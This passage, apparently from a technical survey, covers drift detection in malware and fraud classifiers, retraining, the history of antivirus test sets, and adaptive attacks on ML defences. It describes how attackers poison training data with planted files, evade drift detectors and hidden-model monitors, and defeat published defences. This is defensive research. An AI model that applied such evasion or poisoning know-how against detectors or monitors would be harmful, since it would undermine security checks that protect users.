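The method needs a measure of how unusual a file is for its class, such as its position relative to the classifier's decision boundary, and a set of calibration files with known labels. A new file's p-value for a class is the share of that class's calibration files that are at least as unusual as the new file. For example, if a classifier labels a file as benign and 30 of 1,000 benign calibration files are at least as unusual, the p-value is 0.03. If the rejection threshold is 0.05, the system withholds the verdict.

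A p-value differs from the classifier's probability, which only compares the classes with each other. A file unlike anything in the training data may get a 99% probability of being benign because it resembles malware even less. Its p-value for the benign class can still be very low. Transcend calls the p-value of the predicted class the file's credibility, and computes its confidence as 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class. A file with p-values of 0.40 for benign and 0.35 for malicious is credible as a benign file, but its confidence is only 0.65 because it fits the malicious class almost as well.

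If new files come from the same population as the calibration files, about 5% of correctly classified ones will fall below a threshold of 0.05 by chance. A company that scans 10,000 files a day should expect around 500 rejections when nothing has changed, and a lasting rise above that suggests drift. Developers set a separate threshold for each class, and must choose between more accurate verdicts and fewer rejections. Rejected files go into quarantine for an analyst, who may add them to the training data.

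*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot) reports that Transcendent roughly matches and sometimes surpasses Transcend with less computation. The benefit of rejection depends on the data. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested an Android detector that could set aside a fixed number of apps instead of classifying them. The study used two collections, each with two sets of features, and trained the detector on the first year of each collection. The table gives F1 averaged over the later test periods (AUT).

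| Apps | Features | No rejections | 100 rejections | 200 rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | Drebin | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 2014–2018 | Ramda | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 2021–2023 | Drebin | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 2021–2023 | Ramda | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

With 400 rejections, the score was 0.75 in the third row and only 0.51 in the fourth. Researchers usually set such budgets by the month, and 400 a month would be about 9% of the newer collection's apps. A detector that rejects its hardest files can score better on the rest without having improved, so its F1 means little without the share of files it rejected.

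CADE, a system from 2021, looks for files that lie far from every known class. A neural network compresses each file's features into a few numbers, placing files of the same class close together and files of different classes far apart. For each class, CADE records the centre, the median distance of its members from the centre, and how much those distances typically vary (the median absolute deviation, or MAD). A new file's score for the class is

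|distance from the centre − median distance| / MAD

CADE takes a file's lowest score across all classes and treats the file as drifting if that score is high, for example above 3.5. Suppose a file lies 2.4 from the centre of family A, whose members have a median distance of 1.0 and a MAD of 0.2. Its score for A is 7. The file also lies 3.6 from the centre of family B, which is more scattered, with a median of 2.0 and a MAD of 0.8. Its score for B is 2. CADE does not flag the file because, although it is farther from B's centre than from A's, its distance from B's centre is ordinary for a member of B.

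Detectors also miss malware from known families that have changed. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) trained a decision-tree model on Windows files that had appeared by September 2019 and tested it on the following 12 months. In the first test month, it missed 50% of malware from families absent from its training data, but less than 4% from families it had learned. In September 2020, it missed 27% of malware from new families and 15% from known ones. New families made up 15% of malware that month, so about three quarters of the missed files belonged to known families that had changed. An alarm for unfamiliar files would catch these only if the changes had also made them unlike other files in their family.

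### When only the base rate changes

An error-rate alarm can also go off when the detector works as well as ever. Accuracy depends on the base rate π:

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × specificity

Specificity is the share of legitimate items that the detector lets through, or 1 minus the false positive rate. The table shows two detectors whose recall and specificity stay fixed while the share of malicious items falls from 50% to 5%.

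| Detector | Measure | 50% malicious | 5% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 85%, specificity 85% | Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| | Precision | 85% | 23% |
| | F1 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Recall 90%, specificity 70% | Accuracy | 80% | 71% |
| | Precision | 75% | 14% |
| | F1 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

An alarm on precision or F1 would go off for both detectors, and an alarm on accuracy would go off for the second. Prati and de Faria simulated such shifts in the base rate and found that, with a detector like the second one, the probability that DDM raised a false alarm during a run was up to 70 percentage points higher than when the base rate stayed the same.

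Their remedy is to monitor recall and specificity, which do not contain π. The way of averaging matters too. Recall pooled over a stretch of time gives most weight to the days with the most attacks, so the base rate creeps back in. Prati and de Faria therefore update recall only when the label of a malicious item arrives:

recall ← α × recall + (1 − α) × (1 if the detector flagged the item, otherwise 0)

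The monitor updates specificity in the same way, using only legitimate items. With α = 0.98, each average covers roughly the last 50 items of its class. The monitor subtracts a reference value, taken from a warm-up period, from each average, squares the difference, and divides it by its variance. It then adds the two results and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

The monitor checks the sum after every item, so a threshold that rarely gives a false alarm on a single check can often give one over a whole run. A standard threshold produced false alarms in 8% to 68% of runs in which nothing changed. Prati and de Faria chose thresholds by simulation so that 5% of unchanged runs gave an alarm. With these thresholds, shifts in the base rate caused false alarms in no more than 5% of runs. The monitor detected a 20-point fall in specificity 86% of the time, but a 20-point fall in recall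 only 53%, because malicious items are scarcer. In runs of 1,000 items, it detected the fall in recall 19% of the time when about 25 malicious items followed the change, and 85% of the time when about 250 did.

The monitor also worked on four real datasets, but only after the researchers shuffled items within each class and imposed the shifts themselves. When they kept the original order of the electricity-market and airline data, the same thresholds gave false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs, because those datasets drift on their own. Stricter thresholds that stopped the false alarms also stopped nearly all the true ones. The monitor can therefore rule out false alarms caused by prior shift, but not those caused by ordinary drift.

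Periods with no fraud can also cause false alarms, because recall is then zero divided by zero, which some software records as 0%. In a public dataset of card payments with a fraud rate of 0.17%, 38% of windows of 1,000 payments contained no fraud. The share would have been 18% if fraud had arrived at an even rate, but fraudsters work in bursts. Prati and de Faria report no recall value for such windows.

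### Monitoring with late and missing labels

Prati and de Faria use the detector's own estimate until a payment's label arrives. If the detector lets through a payment that it gives a 30% probability of fraud, the monitor counts it as 0.3 of a missed fraud and 0.7 of a correct decision. When the label arrives, the monitor replaces the fractions with the true result. The monitor keeps the estimate permanently for a blocked payment that nobody checks.

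This method is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses. In one run on the card payments, the detector's raw scores gave an estimated F1 of 0.95 when the true value was 0.012, because they counted nearly every blocked payment as fraud. After the researchers corrected the scores with the labels received so far, the estimate was 0.011.

The researchers repeated the test with 15 random draws. They hid the labels of all but a random 10% of flagged payments, which works like random release. Recall calculated from known labels alone was 43 percentage points too low. The corrected scores reduced the error to 1 point, but it grew to 14 points when labels also arrived late, and F1 came out about two thirds too low. On network-attack data, recall was accurate but precision was 9 points too low. Weighting each checked payment by the inverse of its probability of being checked, as Stripe does, kept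 recall within half a point of the true value on both datasets when the monitor weighted old and new payments equally. However, the researchers knew the exact probabilities because they simulated the checks.

The correction can make the recall estimate less accurate when label delays differ by class. In a simulation where every label eventually arrived but frauds took longer to confirm, recall calculated from known labels was almost right, while the corrected figure was about 5 points too high.

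Adversarial drift is the hardest case for this method. A new kind of fraud succeeds because the detector gives it a low probability of fraud. Until the labels arrive, the monitor therefore counts it as almost entirely genuine, and the correction is out of date. If labels take longer to arrive than the monitor's memory lasts, the reported recall is based only on the detector's own estimates.

### Opponents who know about the alarm

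Opponents have a reason to avoid setting off a drift alarm, since it leads to retraining. Sethi and Kantardzic designed their Predict-Detect framework for this case. It trains two models on separate sets of features. One gives the verdicts that opponents can observe, and the other stays hidden. Opponents who study the visible model alter only the features it uses, so the hidden model still classifies many of their items as malicious. A rise in disagreement between the models sets off the alarm, so no labels are needed to detect drift. The items the models disagree about are also the most useful ones to label.

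On simulated attacks, the framework detected drift that conventional methods with partial labels missed, and it needed labels for fewer than 6% of items on average. The framework depends on opponents not discovering the hidden model. An opponent who imitates legitimate items in every respect would deceive both models without increasing their disagreement.

Yang and colleagues tested a malware classifier together with a drift detector. Analysts inspected the 500 files that the drift detector ranked as most unusual in a month, which was about 8% of the Windows files and 12% of the Android apps. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malware benign and the drift detector did not rank it among those 500.

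Larger changes to a file were generally more effective against the classifier alone. With CADE added, attackers' success could fall as the changes grew, because heavily altered files no longer resembled anything in the training data. Transcendent, by contrast, scored files in this study by their distance from a decision boundary, so a file unlike any other can still look typical if it lies far on the benign side.

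A robustness test of the classifier alone can therefore rank attacks in the wrong order for a system that includes a drift detector. Two drift detectors can also respond differently to the same attack, so results for one do not carry over to the other. The attackers in the study knew only about 10% of the training data, and the researchers measured success on altered copies of older malware, not on malware that was new in the test month.

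### Retraining and choosing what to label

A company can retrain its detector on a schedule or when an alarm signals drift. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compares both approaches with never retraining, using four types of model and 20 combinations of malware families. One of its three alarms, a one-class support vector machine, learns the region that contains most of the old files and then tracks how many new files fall outside it. Retraining after an alarm was only slightly less accurate than scheduled retraining and required fewer new models. In an earlier study of this kind, which Kalný and colleagues cite, Mishra and Stamp trained about 40% fewer models and stayed within half a percentage point of the accuracy of scheduled retraining. Retraining less often saves computing, but each retraining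 still requires labelled files.

Labels are scarce. McFadden and colleagues cite estimates that up to 10,000 apps reach the Google Play store in a day, while an average company can examine 80 files. Active learning uses a rule to choose which files to label, often those the detector is least certain about, and retrains the detector on the results.

Even a small labeling budget helps. A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, cited by Alharbi and Syed, found that without updates, the F1 of an Android classifier trained on a year of data fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months. Saul and colleagues measured the effect of updates on their Windows files. Each month, they retrained one version of their decision-tree model with labels for a random 1% of the previous month's files, or about 66 files. The table gives averages over 12 months.

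| Detector | New labels | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, never updated | None | 93.6% | 0.10% | 0.966 |
| Decision trees, updated monthly | 1% of files | 95.8% | 0.08% | 0.978 |
| Trident | None | 96.4% | 0.03% | 0.982 |

The F1 of the model without updates fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over the year, a decline that the averages don't show. Trident combines that model with a language model's verdicts and with rules about what a program does when it runs, which the language model wrote from the first month's malware. Its F1 was 0.975 at both the start and end of the year. Malware authors can easily change a file's size or layout, but changing what the program does is harder, which probably explains much of the stability.

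However, the language model may have been trained on these files, because its training data extend years past their publication. Saul and colleagues checked by writing new rules from malware first seen in 2026 and testing them on other malware from that year. Recall was 93.9%, compared with 94.2% on the old files. This makes memorisation a less likely explanation for the high recall, but it can't show how quickly the rules become outdated, because the files used to write and test them came from the same year.

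Saul and colleagues chose their 1% at random because more complex ways of choosing had done about as well in tests by the dataset's publishers. The same labels can also give an unbiased estimate of recall if the company tests the detector on them before retraining. But with 66 files a month, about 38 of them malicious, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points, which is more than the recall the detector typically loses in a month.

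Retraining a classifier on new labels may not be enough if its features are out of date. When drift occurred, Ceschin and colleagues updated the method for selecting features as well as the classifier. This improved F1 by 22% on one Android collection and by 9% on another, compared with retraining the classifier alone.

### Training on wrong or planted labels

A company without enough analysts can let the detector label new items itself and retrain on the labels it is confident about. Some jailbreak detectors do this, and Berruz Chungata and colleagues mention a malware method, MORPH, that does too. The detector's mistakes can then become its training data. Suppose 1,000 malicious files arrive in a month and the detector confidently labels 100 of them benign. The next version trains on those 100 wrong labels and is likely to miss more such files. If the company also scores the new version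 against these labels, every repeated mistake counts as correct. Sending analysts only the least certain files doesn't correct these mistakes, because the detector was confident about them.

Correct labels do not remove the risk if opponents can influence which files the company trains on. Yang and colleagues assumed that analysts labelled every training file correctly. Their simulated attackers altered harmless files and added them to the training data, so that the retrained model would associate the alteration with harmless software. Malware with the same alteration could then pass as harmless.

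Adding more such files sometimes made the attack less successful. CADE's neural network had to tell the planted files apart, which moved them away from ordinary harmless files, so they looked like drift. The effect was strongest on the Android apps, which have many more features than the network can represent in detail. It is a by-product of CADE's design, so a company could not rely on it with a different drift detector. Testing the retrained model on ordinary files would not reveal the attack either, because the attack leaves the model's performance on files without the alteration largely intact.

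## Retiring old test data and replacing it

A company that runs a detector can test it on its own recent traffic, but someone choosing between antivirus products usually relies on a laboratory that tests many products on the same collection of malware. That collection goes out of date as malware changes, and it becomes easier once vendors know which files are in it and add detection for each one. The laboratories therefore need a rule for dropping old files and a source of new ones.

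### The WildList

According to the antivirus company Kaspersky, the researcher Joe Wells started the WildList, a list of viruses infecting real computers, in July 1993. Bontchev (1999) recalls in *The WildList—Still Useful?* that researchers knew of thousands of viruses, but Wells had noticed that only a small percentage seemed to be spreading. Volunteers reported a virus only if they had received a sample from a real incident and identified it with certainty. The February 1995 edition appears in Virus Bulletin's *The WildList* (1995). Its compilers removed any virus that nobody had reported for over a year and warned that the list did not show which viruses were common.

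Testers liked the WildList because it was short and every laboratory could use the same one. Gordon, in *What Is Wild?*, found that several certification schemes required products to detect viruses "in the wild", but that companies using certified products still suffered from viruses. By 2007 all three main certification bodies used the list, including Virus Bulletin, a security publisher with its own test laboratory. To earn its VB100 certificate under version 1.0 of the *VB100 Methodology*, a product had to detect every WildList file, a few thousand in all, in three rounds on two versions of Windows. It also had to raise no false alarm on a large collection of clean files.

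### The case against the list

In *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList!*, Marx and Dessmann (2007), of the German laboratory AV-Test, criticized the WildList for accepting only malware that copies itself, which meant viruses, worms and a few other programs for DOS and Windows. Criminals had meanwhile moved to Trojans, which do not spread by themselves but steal data such as banking passwords. By one vendor's count, Trojans made up 83% of new malware in the first half of 2007 and worms 8%. Only one of the ten threats that Microsoft's products blocked most often on users' computers could have qualified for the list.

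AV-Test received about 10,000 new malicious files a month at the end of 2004 and about 225,000 a month by mid-2007. Monthly additions to the WildList, meanwhile, fell from an average of 36 in 2005 to 20 in early 2007. The file counts exaggerate the gap, because malware authors can produce thousands of variants of one program. The Microsoft ranking is better evidence, since it lists threats by how often users encountered them.

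The list also depended on a few volunteers. It named 84 reporters in May 2007, but only 11 had anything to report that month. Most reporters worked for antivirus companies, which might prefer to report only what their own products already detected, though Marx and Dessmann called this speculation. Each edition appeared about 40 days after the month it covered. Many testers used a three-month-old edition to give vendors time to catch up, so a file could be five months old before they tested a product on it. The list's owner also sold certifications, and so could earn more if the tests were easy to pass.

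Landesman defended the WildList in *The wild WildList* (Virus Bulletin, 2007), arguing that a fixed, definable standard had improved detection in every product and pushed vendors to share samples. That is a good argument for a minimum standard, but a product could meet it and still miss most of the malware its users encountered.

Marx and Dessmann wanted the WildList to keep old worms that were still spreading. Worms such as Netsky were years old but still dominated malicious email, because people had never cleaned the infected computers that sent them. The complaint about dead viruses came from a columnist, Seltzer (2008), in *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem*. He found two Windows 95 viruses in the April 2008 edition that almost certainly could not run on Windows XP or Vista, the systems for which vendors sought certification, yet a product could lose its VB100 for missing one. *The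 “undead” WildList*, a post by the Austrian test laboratory AV-Comparatives, mentions boot-sector viruses from ten years earlier that were still in the tests.

Netsky and the Windows 95 viruses were both old, but only Netsky could still infect a customer. Apart from one automatic deletion rule, a virus came off the list only after reporters stated that it had stopped circulating, and they had little reason to say so. Marx and Dessmann instead proposed keeping an entry only while somebody still reported it.

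According to the security company Cyren, an extended WildList released in August 2011 no longer required malware to copy itself. Virus Bulletin used the list for several more years, then replaced it with its own set, which it refreshes often. Verizon, whose ICSA unit ran the list, eventually ended it. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include vendors and laboratories, started a successor called the ThreatList. After trials in 2024 and 2025, AMTSO halted the project and planned to move its main features to the Real-Time Threat List.

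### The Real-Time Threat List

Zwienenberg (2013) described the Real-Time Threat List (RTTL) as a continuous feed of files and web addresses that vendors upload and testers download. Contributors can attach data about where and how often they have seen a file. According to AMTSO's *The Real Time Threat List (RTTL)* (2025), it receives about 75,000 submissions a month, and members who want full access must upload at least 200 samples a day. About 90% of the submissions are malicious, so testers have to remove the roughly 7,500 a month that are not.

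The feed removes the WildList's delay and its restriction to self-copying malware, but it does less to reduce dependence on vendors. National and regional computer emergency teams supply between 225 and 800 of the 18,500 weekly submissions, or 1% to 4%. Most of the rest presumably comes from members, many of which sell the products under test. A vendor can upload only what it has noticed. AMTSO (2025) reports that about 30% of new threats appear in the feed before any other source has them, but it bases that figure on its own members' data.

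### Rules for choosing samples

AMTSO's *Sample Selection for Testing* (2016) covers how to collect, validate and classify samples. It recommends that testers collect their own samples where they can, independently of vendors. The samples should be recent, because few users are likely to meet a five-year-old Trojan even if it works as well as a new one, and a malicious web address may be obsolete after a day. They should also be diverse and prevalent (encountered by many users). Adding thousands of near-copies to reach a round number does not improve a test, because testers usually check samples less carefully when there are more of them.

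Validation means showing that a sample still works, preferably by running it in the same environment as the test. AMTSO rejects the easier method of scanning the file with several antivirus products and relying on their verdicts. A product may flag a broken file, and vendors sometimes copy one another's mistakes. If the same products are in the test, their own verdicts help determine which samples they are tested on. Scanning may also reveal the test set to vendors in advance, because many products send unknown files or queries to their makers' servers.

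Researchers who label files with VirusTotal use the method AMTSO rejects. Virus Bulletin also used it for several versions of the VB100, scanning its samples with multiple engines after each test and examining doubtful ones by hand.

Fresh samples are harder to label reliably, because engines need weeks or months to recognise some malware. As a compromise, AMTSO lets testers run the products on all samples immediately, validate the samples afterwards, and count only the valid ones. This works if testers validate the files by running them, but if they rely on how many engines flag each file, they tend to discard the hardest samples. Suppose a product detects 980 of 1,000 malicious files, or 98%. If other engines don't yet recognise 16 of the 20 files it missed, the tester drops those 16, and the score rises to 980 out of 984, or 99.6%, which is above the 99.5% detection rate required for Grade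 A+ in the VB100.

AMTSO's *Documents* page now lists the rules on sample selection and validation as archived. Newer guidance from March 2025 covers sandboxes, the isolated machines on which analysts run suspect programs, and AMTSO extended it in September 2026 to cases in which the sample is a language model. AMTSO also has newer guidance on scams and phishing (May 2026) and "agentic" security products (September 2026).

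### Live tests

In a live test, products have their latest updates and a working internet connection, and the laboratory uses new samples each time. AV-Comparatives (2015) lets every component of a product act, so a program with a weak web filter can still score well if it stops malware by detecting malicious behaviour. The VB100 is narrower because it has products scan files without running them.

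Virus Bulletin (2025) plans to run VB100 tests every month in 2026 and to test each product four times a year. Vendors get at least ten days' notice and may send an updated version. Testing starts on the first working day of the month. Virus Bulletin checks the samples five or six working days later and discards doubtful ones. Vendors then have at least a week to dispute the results.

Nobody can repeat a live test exactly, because by the following week the vendors' servers recognise files that they did not know on the day of the test. *Testing of Dynamic Detection* (2007), a paper from AV-Test, explains that this matters because a laboratory must be able to reproduce a result that a vendor doubts. Logs and saved copies of the test machine show what happened, but not what the product would do in a second run.

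### Frozen tests

In a frozen test, testers stop a product's updates on a set date and test it on malware that first appeared after that date. This applies the time-ordered test from the research literature to a complete commercial product. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* (2012) is an example.

1. The laboratory kept each product with the updates it had on 1 March 2012.
2. It collected 4,138 malware samples that appeared around 2 March. All were circulating widely, and no two were of the same variant.
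3. It disconnected the products from the internet and scanned the samples.
4. For the 11 products whose vendors had asked for this, it ran every sample that the scan had missed, to see whether the product stopped the malware by its behaviour.
5. It combined the results with the number of clean files each product had flagged in an earlier test, and lowered the awards of products with too many false alarms.

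Scanning alone detected between 47% and 95% of the samples, depending on the product. Qihoo's product detected 95% but had also flagged 149 clean files, while Microsoft's detected 77% and had flagged none. Running the missed samples raised detection from 53% to 82% for PC Tools and from 82% to 97% for Bitdefender, but made no difference for four of the 11 products.

In AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014), products received half credit for each sample on which they asked the user what to do. eScan blocked 851 of 1,200 samples by itself, let one through and left 348 to the user, which gave it a score of 85%. It would have scored 71% with no credit for user decisions and almost 100% with full credit.

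The laboratory repeated the test in 2015 (AV-Comparatives, *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015*, 2016). The table gives protection rates for six products that took part in all three years. The 2012 figures for Microsoft and Fortinet cover scanning only.

| | 2012 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date updates stopped | 1 March | 7 March | 3 March |
| New malware samples | 4,138 | 1,200 | 1,463 |
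| Bitdefender | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Kaspersky | 97% | 97% | 92% |
| F-Secure | 91% | 88% | 93% |
| ESET | 87% | 90% | 86% |
| Microsoft | 77% | 75% | 53% |
| Fortinet | 64% | 66% | 51% |

Frozen tests of commercial products avoid part of the problem with old data, because malware authors can install the same products and check their files against them before release. Files that appeared on 2 March 2012 may therefore have got past something close to the versions in the test, whereas nobody writing Android malware in 2015 had reason to evade DREBIN. The one-day gap is also short enough to show how a product copes with the next day's malware, and most customers received updates at least daily.

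The main objection was that products increasingly looked up unknown files on the vendor's servers, which a laboratory can't freeze. If the products had stayed online, the vendors would have added most of the samples to their lists before the test ended. AV-Comparatives therefore disconnected the products, which made the results less representative of the protection that online customers had.

The laboratory called this objection "a marketing excuse". It pointed out that many companies switch off cloud lookups, that the lookups mostly recognise files already known to be malicious, and that in June 2012 some cloud-dependent products still missed many of the March samples. This evidence shows that the cloud was not a complete defence against new malware, but it does not show how much cloud lookups would have improved detection on the first day. Measuring that would have required an online test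 on 2 March.

AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* lists ten frozen tests from May 2009 to 2015 and none after that. The laboratory ran them only if enough vendors signed up. Virus Bulletin had a similar test, which disconnected products from the internet and measured how well they detected malware collected over the next ten days. In its *VB100 methodology* overview, Virus Bulletin announced that it was retiring the test because its relevance had gradually decreased.

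The idea survived in a different form in SE Labs' *Predictive malware response testing methodology* (2018). The British laboratory tests older and older versions of a product offline against a well-known attack. The date of the oldest version that stops the attack shows how far ahead of the attack the product was. The method uses only nine attacks and four altered copies of each, so it gives a case history for each attack but not a detection rate. SE Labs also warns that it does not suit products that rely on cloud services.

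### Research collections stay in use

Researchers rarely retire a collection, because they want to compare new methods with published results. The newest message in the last public TREC corpus dates from July 2007, so a filter's score on it doesn't measure how well the filter catches machine-written spam. The malicious apps in the Drebin collection, a standard Android research set that shares its name with the classifier, date from 2010 to 2012. Recent studies still use old data. In 2025, McFadden and colleagues tested their Android detector on apps from 2014–2018 as well as newer ones, and in 2026, Saul and colleagues published results on Windows files from 2019 and 2020.

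EMBER, a collection of features from about a million Windows files, followed the same course. The first version appeared in 2018 and remained a standard benchmark for years. EMBER2024 replaces it with files from late 2023 to the end of 2024, including some malware that antivirus engines at first missed. The newest file in EMBER2024 is now nearly two years old. In the TESSERACT study, DREBIN's score fell far below its cross-validated result within two years.

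Old collections can't be used to estimate a detector's error today, but they are still useful for some purposes. Measuring how quickly a detector decays requires dated files from the past, and older files have more settled labels. Old collections also allow a fair comparison of two algorithms built from scratch on the same data, provided neither has seen the test files. Language models make that condition harder to meet, since their training data may include old public collections.

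### What replacement costs

After a laboratory replaces its test data, a change in score may come from the product or from the data. Microsoft's rate in the frozen tests fell from 75% to 53% between 2014 and 2015. Chance can't explain a drop that large if the samples are independent, but the 2015 samples may have been harder for that product. The laboratory attributed the high rates of 2012 partly to its own method, which used a shorter collection period and only one sample per variant, and it adjusted its award levels to match.

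The meaning of terms can also change. In the 2012 test, 15 false alarms counted as "few", but 16 were "many" in 2014, and by 2015 the limit for "few" was 10.

Designers of AI benchmarks also lose comparability when they replace a test, and antivirus testers have the advantage that they can keep an old program and run it again. Suppose last year's version of a product scored 90% on last year's samples, and this year's version scores 85% on this year's. It seems to have got worse. If last year's version scores only 60% on the new samples, the five-point fall breaks down as follows:

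85 − 90 = (85 − 60) + (60 − 90) = 25 − 30

The update raised the score by 25 points, and the change in malware lowered it by 30. Guerra and colleagues used old software in this way when they ran past releases of SpamAssassin on later spam. The method has a limit in adversarial fields, because attackers have had an extra year to learn how to get past the old version. The 30-point drop includes their adaptation to that product, so another product might have lost less.

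Testing every product on the same samples at the same time makes it possible to rank them, even if it can't show progress over the years. The frozen tests did this, but the VB100 does not, and Virus Bulletin's *VB100 FAQs* warn readers not to compare products by their VB100 results.

### When to retire a sample

The laboratories have no single agreed rule, but their methods and arguments contain several criteria.

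| Reason to drop a sample or a whole set | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Nobody has reported it recently | The 1995 WildList removed viruses after a year without reports |
| It does not run on current systems | AMTSO advises validating samples in the test environment |
| Vendors have seen it | Virus Bulletin may postpone a test if it has had to share the samples while fixing a fault |
| The set leaves out the main kinds of attack | Marx and Dessmann on Trojans |
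| Its label is doubtful | Laboratories drop samples after a successful dispute |

The rule on exposure comes from version 1.3 of Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology*. The TREC organisers instead protected their private corpora by leaving them with their owners.

Samples that every product detects don't help to separate good products from bad ones, but dropping them would bias the result if they are still circulating, as Netsky was in 2007. The remaining set would contain only difficult cases, so every product would look worse than it is. A laboratory can rank products on a harder set and keep a separate, representative one for estimating protection. Virus Bulletin does something similar by reporting results on a "diversity" set of more obscure malware alongside the certification set.

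### Who decides

The test laboratory makes the final decision on each sample, but vendors influence the choice at several points. Most of the WildList's reporters came from vendors. NSS Labs (2009), a rival laboratory, called the list "extremely biased" for this reason and questioned whether customers should rely on certificates based on it. NSS Labs had a commercial interest in saying so, but its description of the reporters agrees with Marx and Dessmann's count.

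Vendors also pay for many tests. Virus Bulletin tests a product for the VB100 only if its vendor agrees and pays. It publishes the report even if the product fails, and it responds to the question of a conflict of interest by saying that its ethics rules always prevail. Publishing bad results prevents vendors from hiding a failure, but vendors who expect to fail can still choose not to be tested. AMTSO's testing standard relies on disclosure. Virus Bulletin commits under the standard to report how a test is funded and any conflict of interest that could affect the results.

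Vendors may also dispute individual samples. AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* describes one test of 21 products on about 38,000 samples, in which nine vendors raised 38 disputes. The laboratory accepted 25 of them, which affected fewer than one sample in a thousand and changed no rankings.

Vendors have reason to dispute the files their products missed, but not the harmless files their products wrongly flagged as malware, so disputes tend to raise scores. The effect is larger in a small test with a strict threshold. A product that misses 7 of 1,000 files falls short of the 99.5% needed for Grade A+ in the VB100, but if its vendor successfully disputes three of those misses, the remaining four in 997 meet the threshold.

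Giving vendors time to check samples also limits the size of tests. AV-Comparatives cut its frozen test from 4,138 samples to 1,200, partly so that vendors could review the results in time. Virus Bulletin replaced the several thousand samples in its frozen test, which vendors could not dispute, with 750 to 1,000 that they could dispute. For a product that detects 95% of malware, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points with 4,138 samples and 0.8 points with 750. That loss of precision is modest, and the smaller test lets vendors, who have a reason to find mistakes, check the labels, though they look only for mistakes that lower their own scores.

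## Testing a detector against attackers who adapt to it

Time-ordered tests and live tests use attacks that already exist. A detector that does well on these can fail badly against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence under test. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, compared Android malware detectors over 30 months, retraining each one every month with labels for 400 apps. The detector with the highest F1 on unaltered apps scored 0.48. A simulated attacker who knew how that detector worked, and who could only add harmless code, evaded it with 96.5% of the malware it had caught.

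### Nine thousand papers on one problem

In a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini presented another field's experience with adaptive attacks as a warning to alignment researchers. About ten years earlier, researchers had found that they could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for people to notice. In his example, a model identified a tabby cat with 88% confidence, then labelled the altered picture guacamole with 99% confidence. By Carlini's count, researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on such inputs, called adversarial examples, with very limited progress.

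Designers of defences at first tested them only against existing attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share who tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. They pushed the accuracy of every one well below what its designers had claimed, and most gave no protection at all.

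Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, although nearly all of the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single attack beat all thirteen defences, and they concluded that this kind of test cannot be automated. They had picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not show how often published defences fail. The individual failures are hard to dispute, however, because the designers of twelve defences accepted them and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

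Carlini gave the example of a later defence, published at a top security conference. The model classified 92% of the standard test images correctly. When he ran the designers' attack on some of the images, accuracy rose to 100%, which should have warned the designers that the attack was not working. He changed one character in the attack's code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

The best defences have stalled too. Since 2020 researchers have ranked them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The best score rose steadily, then levelled off for four years. Had it kept rising at the same rate, it would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk. *VanillaBench* (2026) took 98 defences from the main CIFAR-10 ranking, and the newest dates from 2024, though this may only mean that researchers stopped submitting. AutoAttack does not adapt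 to each defence, so even these scores may be too high.

### Setting up the test

An adaptive attack comes after the designers have finished the defence. If they then change the defence, the attacker must account for the change. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) likens a final adaptive attack to a final evaluation on test data, which a researcher shouldn't use to tune the model.

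Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask designers to state a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, nobody can say what result would show that the defence fails. If the goal is to get malware labelled as benign, for example, false alarms on harmless files do not count as successful attacks. Capabilities include what changes the attacker may make and how many attempts are allowed.

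The usual rule is to assume that attackers know exactly how the defence works. Cryptographers have long followed this rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, because secrets about a design tend to get out. A designer may still keep something small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system.

Herzog and colleagues show how much an attacker's success depends on what it knows. They let five simulated attackers add up to 100 fragments of harmless code to each malicious app, and varied what each could see. The table gives the attackers' average success against the detectors that had no built-in guarantee against such additions.

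| What the attacker could see | Detected malware that got through |
|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 62% |
| Verdicts and the features the detector reads | 83% |
| Verdicts, features and scores (first attacker) | 61% |
| Verdicts, features and scores (second attacker) | 90% |
| Everything, including the model itself | 96% |

A weak attack can make a detector look strong. Two attackers with the same knowledge differed by 28 points in success rate. Against a neural network called DeepDrebin, the weaker of the two succeeded only 30% of the time, while a third attacker with full knowledge always succeeded.

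Carlini and colleagues list checks that help expose a weak attack. The attack should succeed more often as the attacker is allowed to make larger changes, and with very large changes the classifier should do no better than guessing. An attacker who can see the model should do better than one who can't. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably faulty, and its failure to beat the classifier is not evidence that the defence works. Designers should also test with attacks they did not use in training.

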